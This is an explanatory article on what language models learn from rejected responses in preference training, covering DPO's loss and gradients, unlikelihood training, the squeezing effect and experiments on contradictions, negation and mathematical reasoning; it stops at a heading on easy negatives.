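# What language models learn from rejected responses

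## What is a rejected response, and what could a model learn from it?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and answer well, often with pairs of responses to the same prompt. This training is meant to make the model prefer one response, called the chosen response, over the other, called the rejected response or reject. For example, the chosen response might be an accurate summary of a news article, and the reject a summary of the same article with a wrong date.

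The chosen response in a pair is an example of what to write. It is less clear what a model can learn from the rejected one. A rejected summary with a wrong date might teach the model to be careful with dates, or it might teach only what a page of random characters would have taught. Both are possible because this kind of training changes a set of probabilities.

### How a model gives a probability to a response

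A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give the standard description. A neural network turns the prompt, plus whatever part of the response already exists, into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix converts that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

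$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's probabilities must sum to one, so any method that lowers the probability of one piece of text raises the probability of some other text. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle logit drops from 1 to 0, the middle token's probability falls to about 0.11, and the other two rise to about 0.79 and 0.11, though their logits stay the same.

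The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. The product of hundreds of such numbers is very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of about −1.02, and less probable responses have more negative log-probabilities.

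### From demonstrations to pairs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to use good responses. Developers collect prompts, each with a good response, and train the model to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averaged over the collection, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. This makes the demonstrated responses more probable. The data contain no bad responses, so those become rarer only as a side effect.

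To train on pairs, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. They can use this rule to fit a separate reward model to the pairs. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that receive high scores.

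Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second network. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal as the reinforcement learning it replaces: high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The number beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty. This goal has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

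$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for a chosen response $y^+$ and a reject $y^-$:

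$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\hat{r}(y^+) - \hat{r}(y^-)\right), \qquad \hat{r}(y) = \beta \left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is a response's implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since the start of training. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start, so every margin is zero. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margins.

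Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −12, and training moves them to −19 and −15. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.4, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.51. But the rejected response is still about 55 times as probable as the chosen one. A positive margin measures change from the reference model, so a model can have one and still write the bad answer. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the chosen response had fallen to −23 and the rejected one to −19, the margin would again be 0.4.

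The formula doesn't include the reason a response was rejected. The log-probability of the rejected response is a sum over all its tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a token-weighted alternative, notes that standard DPO treats these tokens alike, whether or not they caused the rejection. A wrong date in a summary gets the same weight as the word "the". Much of the text that DPO trains the model against may be good, since *SLIME* (2026) describes rejected responses as "often fluent and partially correct".

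### Where rejects come from

Many developers take rejected responses from the model they are training. For the Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated several candidates per prompt from each fine-tuned model and had a larger model score them, for most data on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the reject. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, so a reject could have scored as high as 8. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes a similar recipe, except that if any of the six candidates fell into an endless loop, a looping candidate became the reject whatever its score. The DPO baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) samples 16 answers to a factual question and rejects the most frequent wrong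 one as a hard negative (an error that is hard for the model to distinguish from the truth).

Other datasets draw on a pool of different models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has four responses per prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe in *ActiveUltraFeedback* how these are paired. A judge scores all four, the best becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. In about a third of the pairs, the rejected response is therefore the second best of the four and may contain no faults.

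A cheaper method is to take chosen responses from a large model and rejects from a small one. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, one large set of pairs takes its chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and its rejects from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. No judge compares the two, and the developers left the rejects unfiltered. The small model presumably answers some easy prompts correctly, and those answers enter the data as rejects. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, also take rejects from small models, but they run the code and keep only rejects that fail at least one test.

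Developers can also create faulty responses deliberately. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to rewrite correct answers to include a factual error, a calculation error, a logical flaw or an invented fact. They train with KTO, a relative of DPO that does not need matched pairs. For a medical model, *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write "marginally wrong" versions of good outputs, with an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve. The list includes factual inaccuracy and logical flaws, but also brevity, over-verbosity and spelling errors. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) uses a cruder method, creating rejected responses by repeating output 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

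A rejected response is the less preferred of two, so it can be anything from endlessly repeating text to a good answer that came second. Even a plainly wrong one may be wrong only for its prompt. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) starts from this observation and pairs the same two responses again, with the preference reversed, under a prompt that the formerly rejected response satisfies.

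### One prompt, four rejects

As an example, the prompt is "Write a Python function that returns the largest item of a non-empty list of whole numbers", and the chosen response is a function whose body is `return max(xs)`. Four possible rejected responses follow. The two with working code come from an illustration by Cai and colleagues.

| Response | Text | Result on 3, 7, 2 | Result on −3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
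| Chosen | `return max(xs)` | 7 | −1 |
| Gibberish | `)) xs blorp 9 def def ret` | does not run | does not run |
| Off-topic | a paragraph on storing onions | no code | no code |
| Smallest item | `return min(xs)` | 2 | −3 |
| Zero floor | `return max(0, max(xs))` | 7 | 0 |

The gibberish and the onions are degenerate rejects, which are bad at a glance. Someone who knows no Python could discard the gibberish, and could discard the onions just by knowing that the prompt asks for code. The smallest-item function differs from the chosen response by one word, but it gives the wrong result on any list whose items are not all equal. The zero-floor function is a near miss, fluent and mostly right. It fails only when every number in the list is negative, so a programmer who tested it on a few everyday lists would accept it.

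Here, how similar the responses are in text doesn't match how similar they are in behaviour, which complicates any talk of "subtle" rejects. A model could also learn to avoid the near miss without learning anything about negative numbers. The string `max(0,` appears only in the reject, which is also longer. The model could use either difference as a shortcut, a surface feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the training data without being what makes them good or bad. Developers already guard against the length shortcut. The recipe in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* drops any pair in which one answer has more than one and a half times as many tokens as the other, and *Olmo 3* limits the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data.

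Cai and colleagues use their two functions to show how a model could learn different things from different rejected responses. They give each response two scores by hand. The selection score is 1 for code that picks the maximum, −1 for code that picks the minimum and 0 for text unrelated to the task. The floor score is 1 for code with the extra zero and 0 for everything else. In their simplified model of DPO, a training step moves the model in the direction given by the chosen response's scores minus the rejected response's scores.

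Rejecting the smallest-item function then gives a difference of 2 in selection and 0 in floor, which pushes the model towards picking the maximum. Rejecting unrelated text gives 1 and 0, a push in the same direction at half the strength. Rejecting the zero-floor function gives 0 and −1. Both responses share the preference for the maximum, so this step doesn't strengthen it and acts only against the unnecessary zero. Gibberish and text about onions both count as unrelated in this scheme, so rejecting them, however often, would never correct a model that habitually adds the zero. Real networks don't have such tidy coordinates, and a step against gibberish might mostly make gibberish rarer, which is of little use to a model that hardly ever produces it.

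### Two hypotheses and three abilities

Under the hypothesis of subtle failure detection, a model trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses becomes sensitive to the faults that distinguish the rejected ones. After enough near misses like the zero-floor function, it would treat failure to handle a list of negative numbers as a defect, even in programs it has never seen. Under the hypothesis of avoidance of obvious garbage, rejected responses only teach the model to make recognisably bad text, or anything other than the chosen response, less likely, and the particular mistake in a rejected response has little influence on the result. Both hypotheses could hold for the same model, which might learn about faults from some rejected responses and nothing specific from others.

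Evidence on the question is easy to misread, because "the model has learned that this is bad" can refer to three different abilities.

The least a model could learn is to avoid producing a bad response. We can measure this by giving the model the prompt many times and counting how often it writes the zero-floor function. Even if the count is low, the model may have learned nothing about why the function is wrong.

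Ranking is the ability to place a bad response below a good one when both are already written. One can compare the two responses by their implicit rewards or by their plain log-probabilities, and the two comparisons can disagree. In the worked case above, the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, but the rejected response is 55 times as probable.

Detecting a bad response means saying that it is bad. To test this, we put the zero-floor function in the prompt and check whether the model says the function fails, ideally giving an input such as −3, −1 to prove it. Detection depends on the probability of a verdict given the code, whereas DPO on ordinary pairs adjusts the probability of the code given a request. Neither response in such a pair contains a verdict. The same network produces both probabilities, so training one could well affect the other, but the loss does not require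 it to.

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they assumed that a model can know about errors without reproducing them. They wanted a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it could correct them, but still write rare, high-quality code. Likewise, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time. On this view, preference training selects behaviour from knowledge the model already has, and any improvement in its ability to detect errors would be an added benefit.

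A rise in benchmark scores after training on pairs supports neither hypothesis by itself, because the chosen responses could account for all of it. The natural control is a model that gets further supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, without the rejected ones. If training on pairs works better than that, one can replace the real wrong answers with gibberish of equal length and change nothing else. If the model was learning to detect subtle failures, most of the advantage should disappear. If the advantage survives, it did not come from the mistakes in the rejected responses, which supports the hypothesis that the model learns to avoid obvious garbage.

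Ranking tests can also distinguish between the hypotheses if they use near misses the model has not trained on. A model that has learned only to avoid garbage should rank `max(xs)` far above the onion response, but should be no better than before training at ranking `max(xs)` above an unfamiliar near miss. The tests should also include the same fault in different code. For example, a loop that starts with `best = 0` and replaces `best` whenever it finds a larger item fails on exactly the same lists as the zero-floor function, but does not contain the string `max(0,`. If training on the zero-floor function also lowers the loop's rank, the model has learned something about the fault.

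One can also run the check in the other direction by changing the prompt to "return the largest item, or zero if every item is negative". The zero-floor function is now correct, and plain `max(xs)` is the near miss. A model that learned why the zero-floor function was rejected should now prefer it, while a model that learned to avoid that string of characters should still prefer `max(xs)`.

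## What did unlikelihood training teach?

Unlikelihood training is older and simpler than DPO, and it needs no response pairs or reference model. A person or a rule lists the unwanted tokens, and training lowers their probability. Because the list is explicit, it is fairly easy to check whether a model learns anything beyond it.

### Repetitive text and two losses

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to deal with dull and repetitive writing. They trained a 16-layer language model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Given a sentence about the languages in a song, the model was soon just repeating the word "Portuguese". About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with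 0.6% in human text. It also overused common words. On held-out text, its next-word predictions included 11,600 different words, while the text itself contained 18,900.

"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" attributes repetitive text to the usual training objective. Maximising the likelihood of real text improves the probabilities across all possible next tokens, with little regard for which token ranks highest, but greedy decoding uses only the highest-ranked one. The model also trains only on human text, so training doesn't correct the errors that build up when it continues its own writing.

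The unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$. It is zero when $p$ is zero and grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. The token-level version adds this loss to ordinary training at every position $t$ of the human text:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the true next token, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $C_t$ is the list of unwanted tokens. The list contains every token that has already occurred in the passage, except the true next one. After "the cat sat on the", where the next word is "mat", the unwanted tokens are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". The rule is crude but easy to apply. It also penalizes overused common words, since they have nearly always occurred already.

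The sequence-level version penalises repetition in text the model generates itself. The model reads 50 tokens of a real passage and continues it for 100 more. The loss penalises each token that belongs to a phrase the continuation has already used. Welleck and colleagues applied this as a short extra stage of 1,500 updates, about half of them ordinary training.

The table gives their results on test passages. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations (here ten) and returns the most probable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 25 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

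| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Training nearly eliminated repetition and hardly changed how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity. Crowdworkers who saw two continuations and picked the more natural one preferred the model with both losses to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons. The model with only the token-level loss won 17 of 30, which could be chance. When the original model used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier tokens, crowdworkers preferred the model with both losses by 47 to 33, which could also be chance, but a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 30 of 36 comparisons.

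The list of penalised tokens did not have to be accurate for repetition to fall. In a control experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Under greedy decoding, repetition on validation text fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. It fell to 13.0% when they penalised actual repeats. Random penalties helped because so much of the text was repetition that they often hit a repeat, and because every token in a greedy continuation is one that the model rated highest.

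A list of unwanted tokens is easy to write for repetition but harder for toxicity or bias. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) added a reinforcement-learning step that needs no list. The model writes a continuation and receives a reward of one minus the continuation's share of repeated four-token sequences. Training then raises the probability of continuations that scored above their batch's average. In a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adding this step to unlikelihood training cut repeats under greedy decoding from 5.6% to under 1%, at about the same perplexity. With nucleus sampling over most of the probability, repeats were already at 0.6% and the reward made no real difference. The reward measures only repetition, so it gives the model no more information about other faults than the list did.

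### The push equals the probability

The gradient of the loss shows which faults the method can reach. Let $z$ be the logit of the unwanted token and $p$ its probability. The slope of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the slope of the softmax probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying them gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot p(1-p) = p$$

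A training step lowers the unwanted logit in proportion to $p$. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.000001 gets a push of 0.000001, which is as good as none. The method therefore acts only on faults that the model is already inclined to commit, and it eases off as they become rare. Gibberish on the list would teach a fluent model almost nothing. (DPO, which works on log-probabilities, has no such built-in fade for improbable text.)

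The same calculation for any other token $j$, with probability $p_j$, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot (-p\,p_j) = -p_j\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The minus sign means that these logits rise, each in proportion to its token's current probability. In the earlier three-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, penalising the first token pushes its logit down by 0.67 and the other two up by 0.49 and 0.18. The loss doesn't specify what the model should have written instead, so the most probable remaining token gains most, whether or not it is correct.

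Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* that the factor $p/(1-p)$ makes training unstable, because it reaches 99 when $p$ is 0.99. That seems to overstate the danger, since the factor multiplies probabilities that add up to only 0.01. The upward pushes therefore total 0.99, equal to the downward push.

A more practical problem is that the loss, like DPO's, also penalizes the correct tokens in a faulty response, and it can penalize them more strongly than the mistake. Suppose the model writes the zero-floor function, `return max(0, max(xs))`, giving `return` a probability of 0.95 and the unnecessary `0` a probability of 0.1. If the list of tokens to penalize contains every token of the function, the loss pushes down the correct `return` more than nine times as strongly as the mistaken `0`.

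### Contradictions

A program can find repetition by matching strings. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) is a better test of whether the method can correct faults of meaning. Li, Roller and colleagues used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it, or contradicts it. They started with a chatbot already trained on Reddit and other conversations. They gave it ordinary training on about 310,000 pairs without a contradiction, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the second sentence in 110,000 contradictory pairs.

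Before this training, the chatbot usually rated contradictions as more probable than neutral sentences. Its perplexity was 12.5 on contradictions and 36.7 on neutral sentences, and it rated the neutral sentence more probable in only 18% of comparisons. Li and colleagues attributed this to word overlap, since a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. After the training, perplexity was 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral sentences, and the chatbot favored the neutral sentence 78% of the time. It favored a sentence that followed from the first over a contradiction 96% of the time, up from 72%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was smaller in a harder version with whole dialogues as context, where the chatbot favored neutral replies over contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%, and perplexity on contradictions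 rose from 35.9 to 63.5.

One of their examples works like the reversed prompt proposed for the zero-floor function. When a speaker has said that they do not like running, training raises the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowers that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker has said that they do like running, the perplexities after training are 3.1 for "I love running" and 247.1 for "I despise running". A model that had only learned to avoid certain words could not reverse its preference with the context in this way. One example proves little about 5,500 test contradictions, but it suggests that the model had learned something about how a sentence relates to what the speaker said earlier.

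The experiment does not isolate the effect of the bad pairs from Dialogue NLI, because the comparison model was not trained on the good ones. Good pairs alone would hardly raise the perplexity of contradictions twentyfold, though, so the bad ones probably caused most of the increase. The test also measures only ranking, not how often the chatbot contradicts itself when it writes its own replies.

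*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) did count that, with a different chatbot and a separate set of human-labelled contradictions. A classifier judged 79.3% of the original chatbot's replies free of contradiction, and 92.3% after unlikelihood training. In an experiment on toxic prompts, the share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 86.7%. The paper also proposed a new loss, which contrasts each unwanted token with one that the model itself rates highly. After one round with this loss, 95.3% of replies were free of contradiction and 94.5% were safe. So when the negative examples contain a fault of meaning, unlikelihood training can make a model produce that fault less often, as well as rank it lower.

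### Wrong answers in mathematics

In 2026, Mu and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss to train models against flawed reasoning. They had small models attempt mathematics problems and collected 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models assigned high probability, since the gradient can act only on probable ones. They combined these with 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model. They also trained on the correct solutions alone, a control that the contradiction experiment lacked.

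The wrong solutions added little. Across six benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 26.2% of problems on a single attempt after training on correct solutions alone, and 25.6% with the wrong ones added. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 38.8% and 37.0%. Mu and colleagues included the wrong solutions mainly to keep the models' output varied for later reinforcement learning, but after that stage the two versions differed by less than a point. They had given the penalty a weight of only one ten-thousandth, which may have been too small to have much effect. But raising the weight fivefold cut the smaller model's score on one competition from 35.4% to 30.2%.

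*Pivot-SD* (2026) applies the unlikelihood loss only at a few selected points in a failed attempt, because the rest often contains valid syntax and correct algebra that the loss would otherwise penalize.

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to penalise by comparing each token's probability with and without an instruction to reason badly. The model first solves a problem normally. It then writes an instruction to itself to behave like a student with a bad habit, such as skipping a check. Training penalises a token of the solution only if this instruction makes it more probable, and in proportion to the increase. Punctuation is about equally probable either way, so it is mostly not penalised. They also change the loss so that the penalty has less effect on tokens with very high probabilities, as well as those with very low ones. The average score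 on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

These are large gains for training that uses no correct answers, but the model may have learned very little about particular mistakes and instead become more careful in general. Pei and colleagues found that replacing the bad instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article worked nearly as well. The 4-billion-parameter model in the main experiment also began using words that signal second thoughts, such as "Wait", about twice as often on three of the competition sets.

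### Faults outside the list, and recognition

Unlikelihood training reliably teaches a model to avoid the penalised fault, including new cases of the same kind. There is little evidence that it reduces other faults. Li and colleagues provide some incidentally, because they penalised copying phrases from the conversation so far separately from repeating phrases within a reply. When they penalised only copying, repetition within replies fell from 2.1% to 0.7% in small talk and from 61.7% to 32.2% in long answers to questions, but rose from 1.4% to 3.7% in conversations based on Wikipedia articles. Penalising one kind of repetition can therefore make another worse, so a penalty on contradictions can't be expected to improve arithmetic.

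None of the experiments so far required a model to say whether a text was faulty. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing recognition. It used BERT, a model that fills in missing words and often ignores the word "not". The unlikelihood loss trained BERT to give "soul" a low probability as the ending of "Humans do not have a rational …" when the sentence before it was "Humans have a rational soul". Training on 20,000 such examples, and as many without negation to preserve the model's other behaviour, cut BERT's average error rate on negated facts from about 9% to 4%. None of those facts had been in the training data. For "iOS is not developed by", its first guess changed from Apple to Microsoft.

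Hosseini and colleagues then trained the model on labelled examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on a small dataset, it was 74.5% accurate on test pairs containing negation, compared with 65.5% for a BERT that had skipped the unlikelihood stage. With two large datasets, the advantage was 1.8 points and 0.3 points. The researchers suspect that the larger amount of later training erased what the model had learned about negation. So suppression carried over to a kind of judgement in one case, but the model learned to make that judgement from labels.

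Training can also use labels from the start. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) took real pairs of neighbouring sentences, added or removed a "not" in the second, and trained BERT and a similar model to predict whether the second sentence was the true continuation. Training on this and a related task improved results by 1.8% to 9.1% on a large set of questions about negated passages. The altered sentences are near misses, much like the negated sentences that Hosseini and colleagues used, but here the model learns to classify them.

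## What does DPO do to the probability of a rejected response?

Unlike unlikelihood training, DPO strongly pushes down the probability of a rejected response even when the model is already very unlikely to write it. The push weakens only once training has sufficiently increased the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Both behaviors follow from the gradient of the DPO loss.

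### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the DPO loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin. A training step moves the model against this gradient, so it acts to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Both pushes have the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which is larger when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight can make a model's output degenerate.

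Every pair has a margin of zero at the start of training, so the sigmoid factor is 0.5 whether the rejected response is a near miss or gibberish that the reference model already gives almost no probability. The factor falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5, where the pair has about 1/75 of its original influence.

Some pairs reach that point much sooner than others. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 means that the gap between the two log-probabilities has changed by 50. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, a rejected response of 100 gibberish tokens reaches this margin when each token's probability falls to about 61% of its former value. The zero-floor function, `return max(0, max(xs))`, differs from `return max(xs)` in only a few tokens. If one token accounted for the whole change, its probability relative to the correct token's would have to fall by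 a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The model therefore soon stops learning from gibberish, while the near miss keeps much of its weight for far longer. This concentrates DPO training on difficult pairs without anyone having to label them as difficult, but a mislabelled pair that is hard to separate also keeps its weight.

### The push on improbable text

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so we can consider a single rejected token with probability $p$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. Before the weight is applied, a step that lowers $\log p$ therefore lowers the token's logit by $1-p$ and raises each other logit by $p_j$. The table compares these changes with those from unlikelihood training.

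| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood push | DPO push, before the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

DPO seems to handle a near miss better than unlikelihood training does. In the earlier example, unlikelihood training pushed down the correct `return` (0.95) much harder than the mistaken `0` (0.1). DPO pushes `0` down 18 times as strongly as `return`, and the push on `return` cancels because the chosen response begins with the same token in the same context. If a near miss differs from the chosen response in only one place, much of the push is on the mistake. In gibberish, nearly every token is improbable, so nearly every token gets the full push, even though the model hardly ever wrote any of them.

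In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues describe the same effect using the rejected response's probability instead of its logits. The gradient then contains one divided by that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so they warn of unbounded updates. The gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded, because a logit's effect on a small probability shrinks in proportion to that probability. The two factors cancel, and the push on the logits levels off at 1. The problem is that this push doesn't fade as the response becomes improbable.

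Cho and colleagues also point out that a model can minimise the DPO loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. When they trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes through the data, the probability of both responses fell, but that of the rejected one fell faster. They changed the loss by replacing the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values, so that training has little effect on that probability once it is well below where it started. This raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, from 25.3 to 27.2 for the small model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for one with 7 billion parameters. These are small gains from single runs, but they suggest that lowering the probability further was unnecessary.

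### The squeezing effect

When training lowers the probability of a token that was already improbable, the token has little probability to lose, but the rest of the distribution still changes. Suppose four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. A gradient step of size one against D lowers its logit by 0.999 and raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.099.

| | A | B | C | D |
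|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| After a step against D | 0.680 | 0.252 | 0.068 | 0.0002 |
| After a step against A | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

The step against D lowered D's probability by less than 0.001 but raised A's by 0.08. Nearly all of A's gain came from B and C, plausible tokens that nobody had rejected. Their logits rose, but A's rose more, and because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, B and C lost probability. The step against A was milder on the other tokens, since A had plenty of probability to lose, and B and C both gained.

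*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect. It proved that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, a training step against one option always lowers that option's probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for why the alternative rises. One way to reduce an option's probability is to enlarge the sum in the softmax's denominator, and raising the logit of the most likely alternative enlarges it most.

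What happens to the remaining options depends on the distribution. For a small step against token $y$, the algebra above implies that another token $j$ gains probability only if

$$p_j > \sum_i p_i^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the sum of squares is about 0.46. When D is the target, the threshold is 0.459 and only A exceeds it. When A is the target, the threshold is negative, so B, C and D all gain probability. The sum of squares is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability, and subtracting the probability of an unlikely target barely lowers it, so the threshold stays high. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model's distribution is concentrated and the rejected text is very improbable under it. If all tokens are equally probable, the threshold is zero and every token except the target gains.

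The example exaggerates the size of a step because it leaves out the DPO weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, the weight is 0.05, which would make the step twenty times smaller. The example also treats the logits as if they could change independently. In a real network, the same parameters produce the logits for every context, so an update for one context also changes predictions in others.

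It also leaves out the chosen response, which matters more. If DPO rewards C and penalises D in the same context, Ren shows that the pushes on all the other tokens cancel, so only C's logit rises and only D's falls. The same unit step then gives 0.513, 0.257, 0.230 and 0.0003, and the most likely token loses probability. But two responses share a context only until their first differing token. After "I think" in one and "I don't" in the other, the model is predicting different continuations, and the cancellation weakens. Gibberish usually differs from the chosen response at the first token, so little of the push against it should cancel.

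Ren tested the combined effect in a small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary and random chosen and rejected sequences. Training on the chosen sequences alone flattened the predictions. Also training against the rejected sequences with equal strength made the predictions more concentrated.

### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. For 500 prompts from each dataset, they tracked many responses besides the two in the pair, including ChatGPT's rewordings of both, replies to other prompts, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

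During DPO, almost all the tracked responses became less probable, eventually including the chosen ones. To find where the probability went, the experiment measured the log-probability of the model's most probable next token at each position in a chosen response, given the response's actual text up to that point. The sum over a response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

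The tokens in that sum don't form a text the model would write, because each is the most likely token after the preceding words of the chosen response, not after the model's own earlier top choices. The rise shows that the model assigned much more probability to its top choice at each position, but not that those choices were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. This is plausible, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

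If improbable rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more probable before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter model by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning and then running DPO as usual. Other responses lost probability more slowly than they did without this change, and the log-probability of the model's most probable tokens dropped when DPO began.

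The model's answers improved too. Before DPO, the model that had trained on the rejected responses was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons whether ChatGPT or Claude judged. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, though Claude gave it 52% at two epochs and 54% at six. The modified model had also seen twice as many responses during supervised fine-tuning, so weaker squeezing may not account for the whole gain. Still, training a model on the bad answers first could make rejecting them more useful. On-policy rejected responses should have a similar advantage, since a model that has just written a response probably gave it a fair probability.

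### Easy negatives

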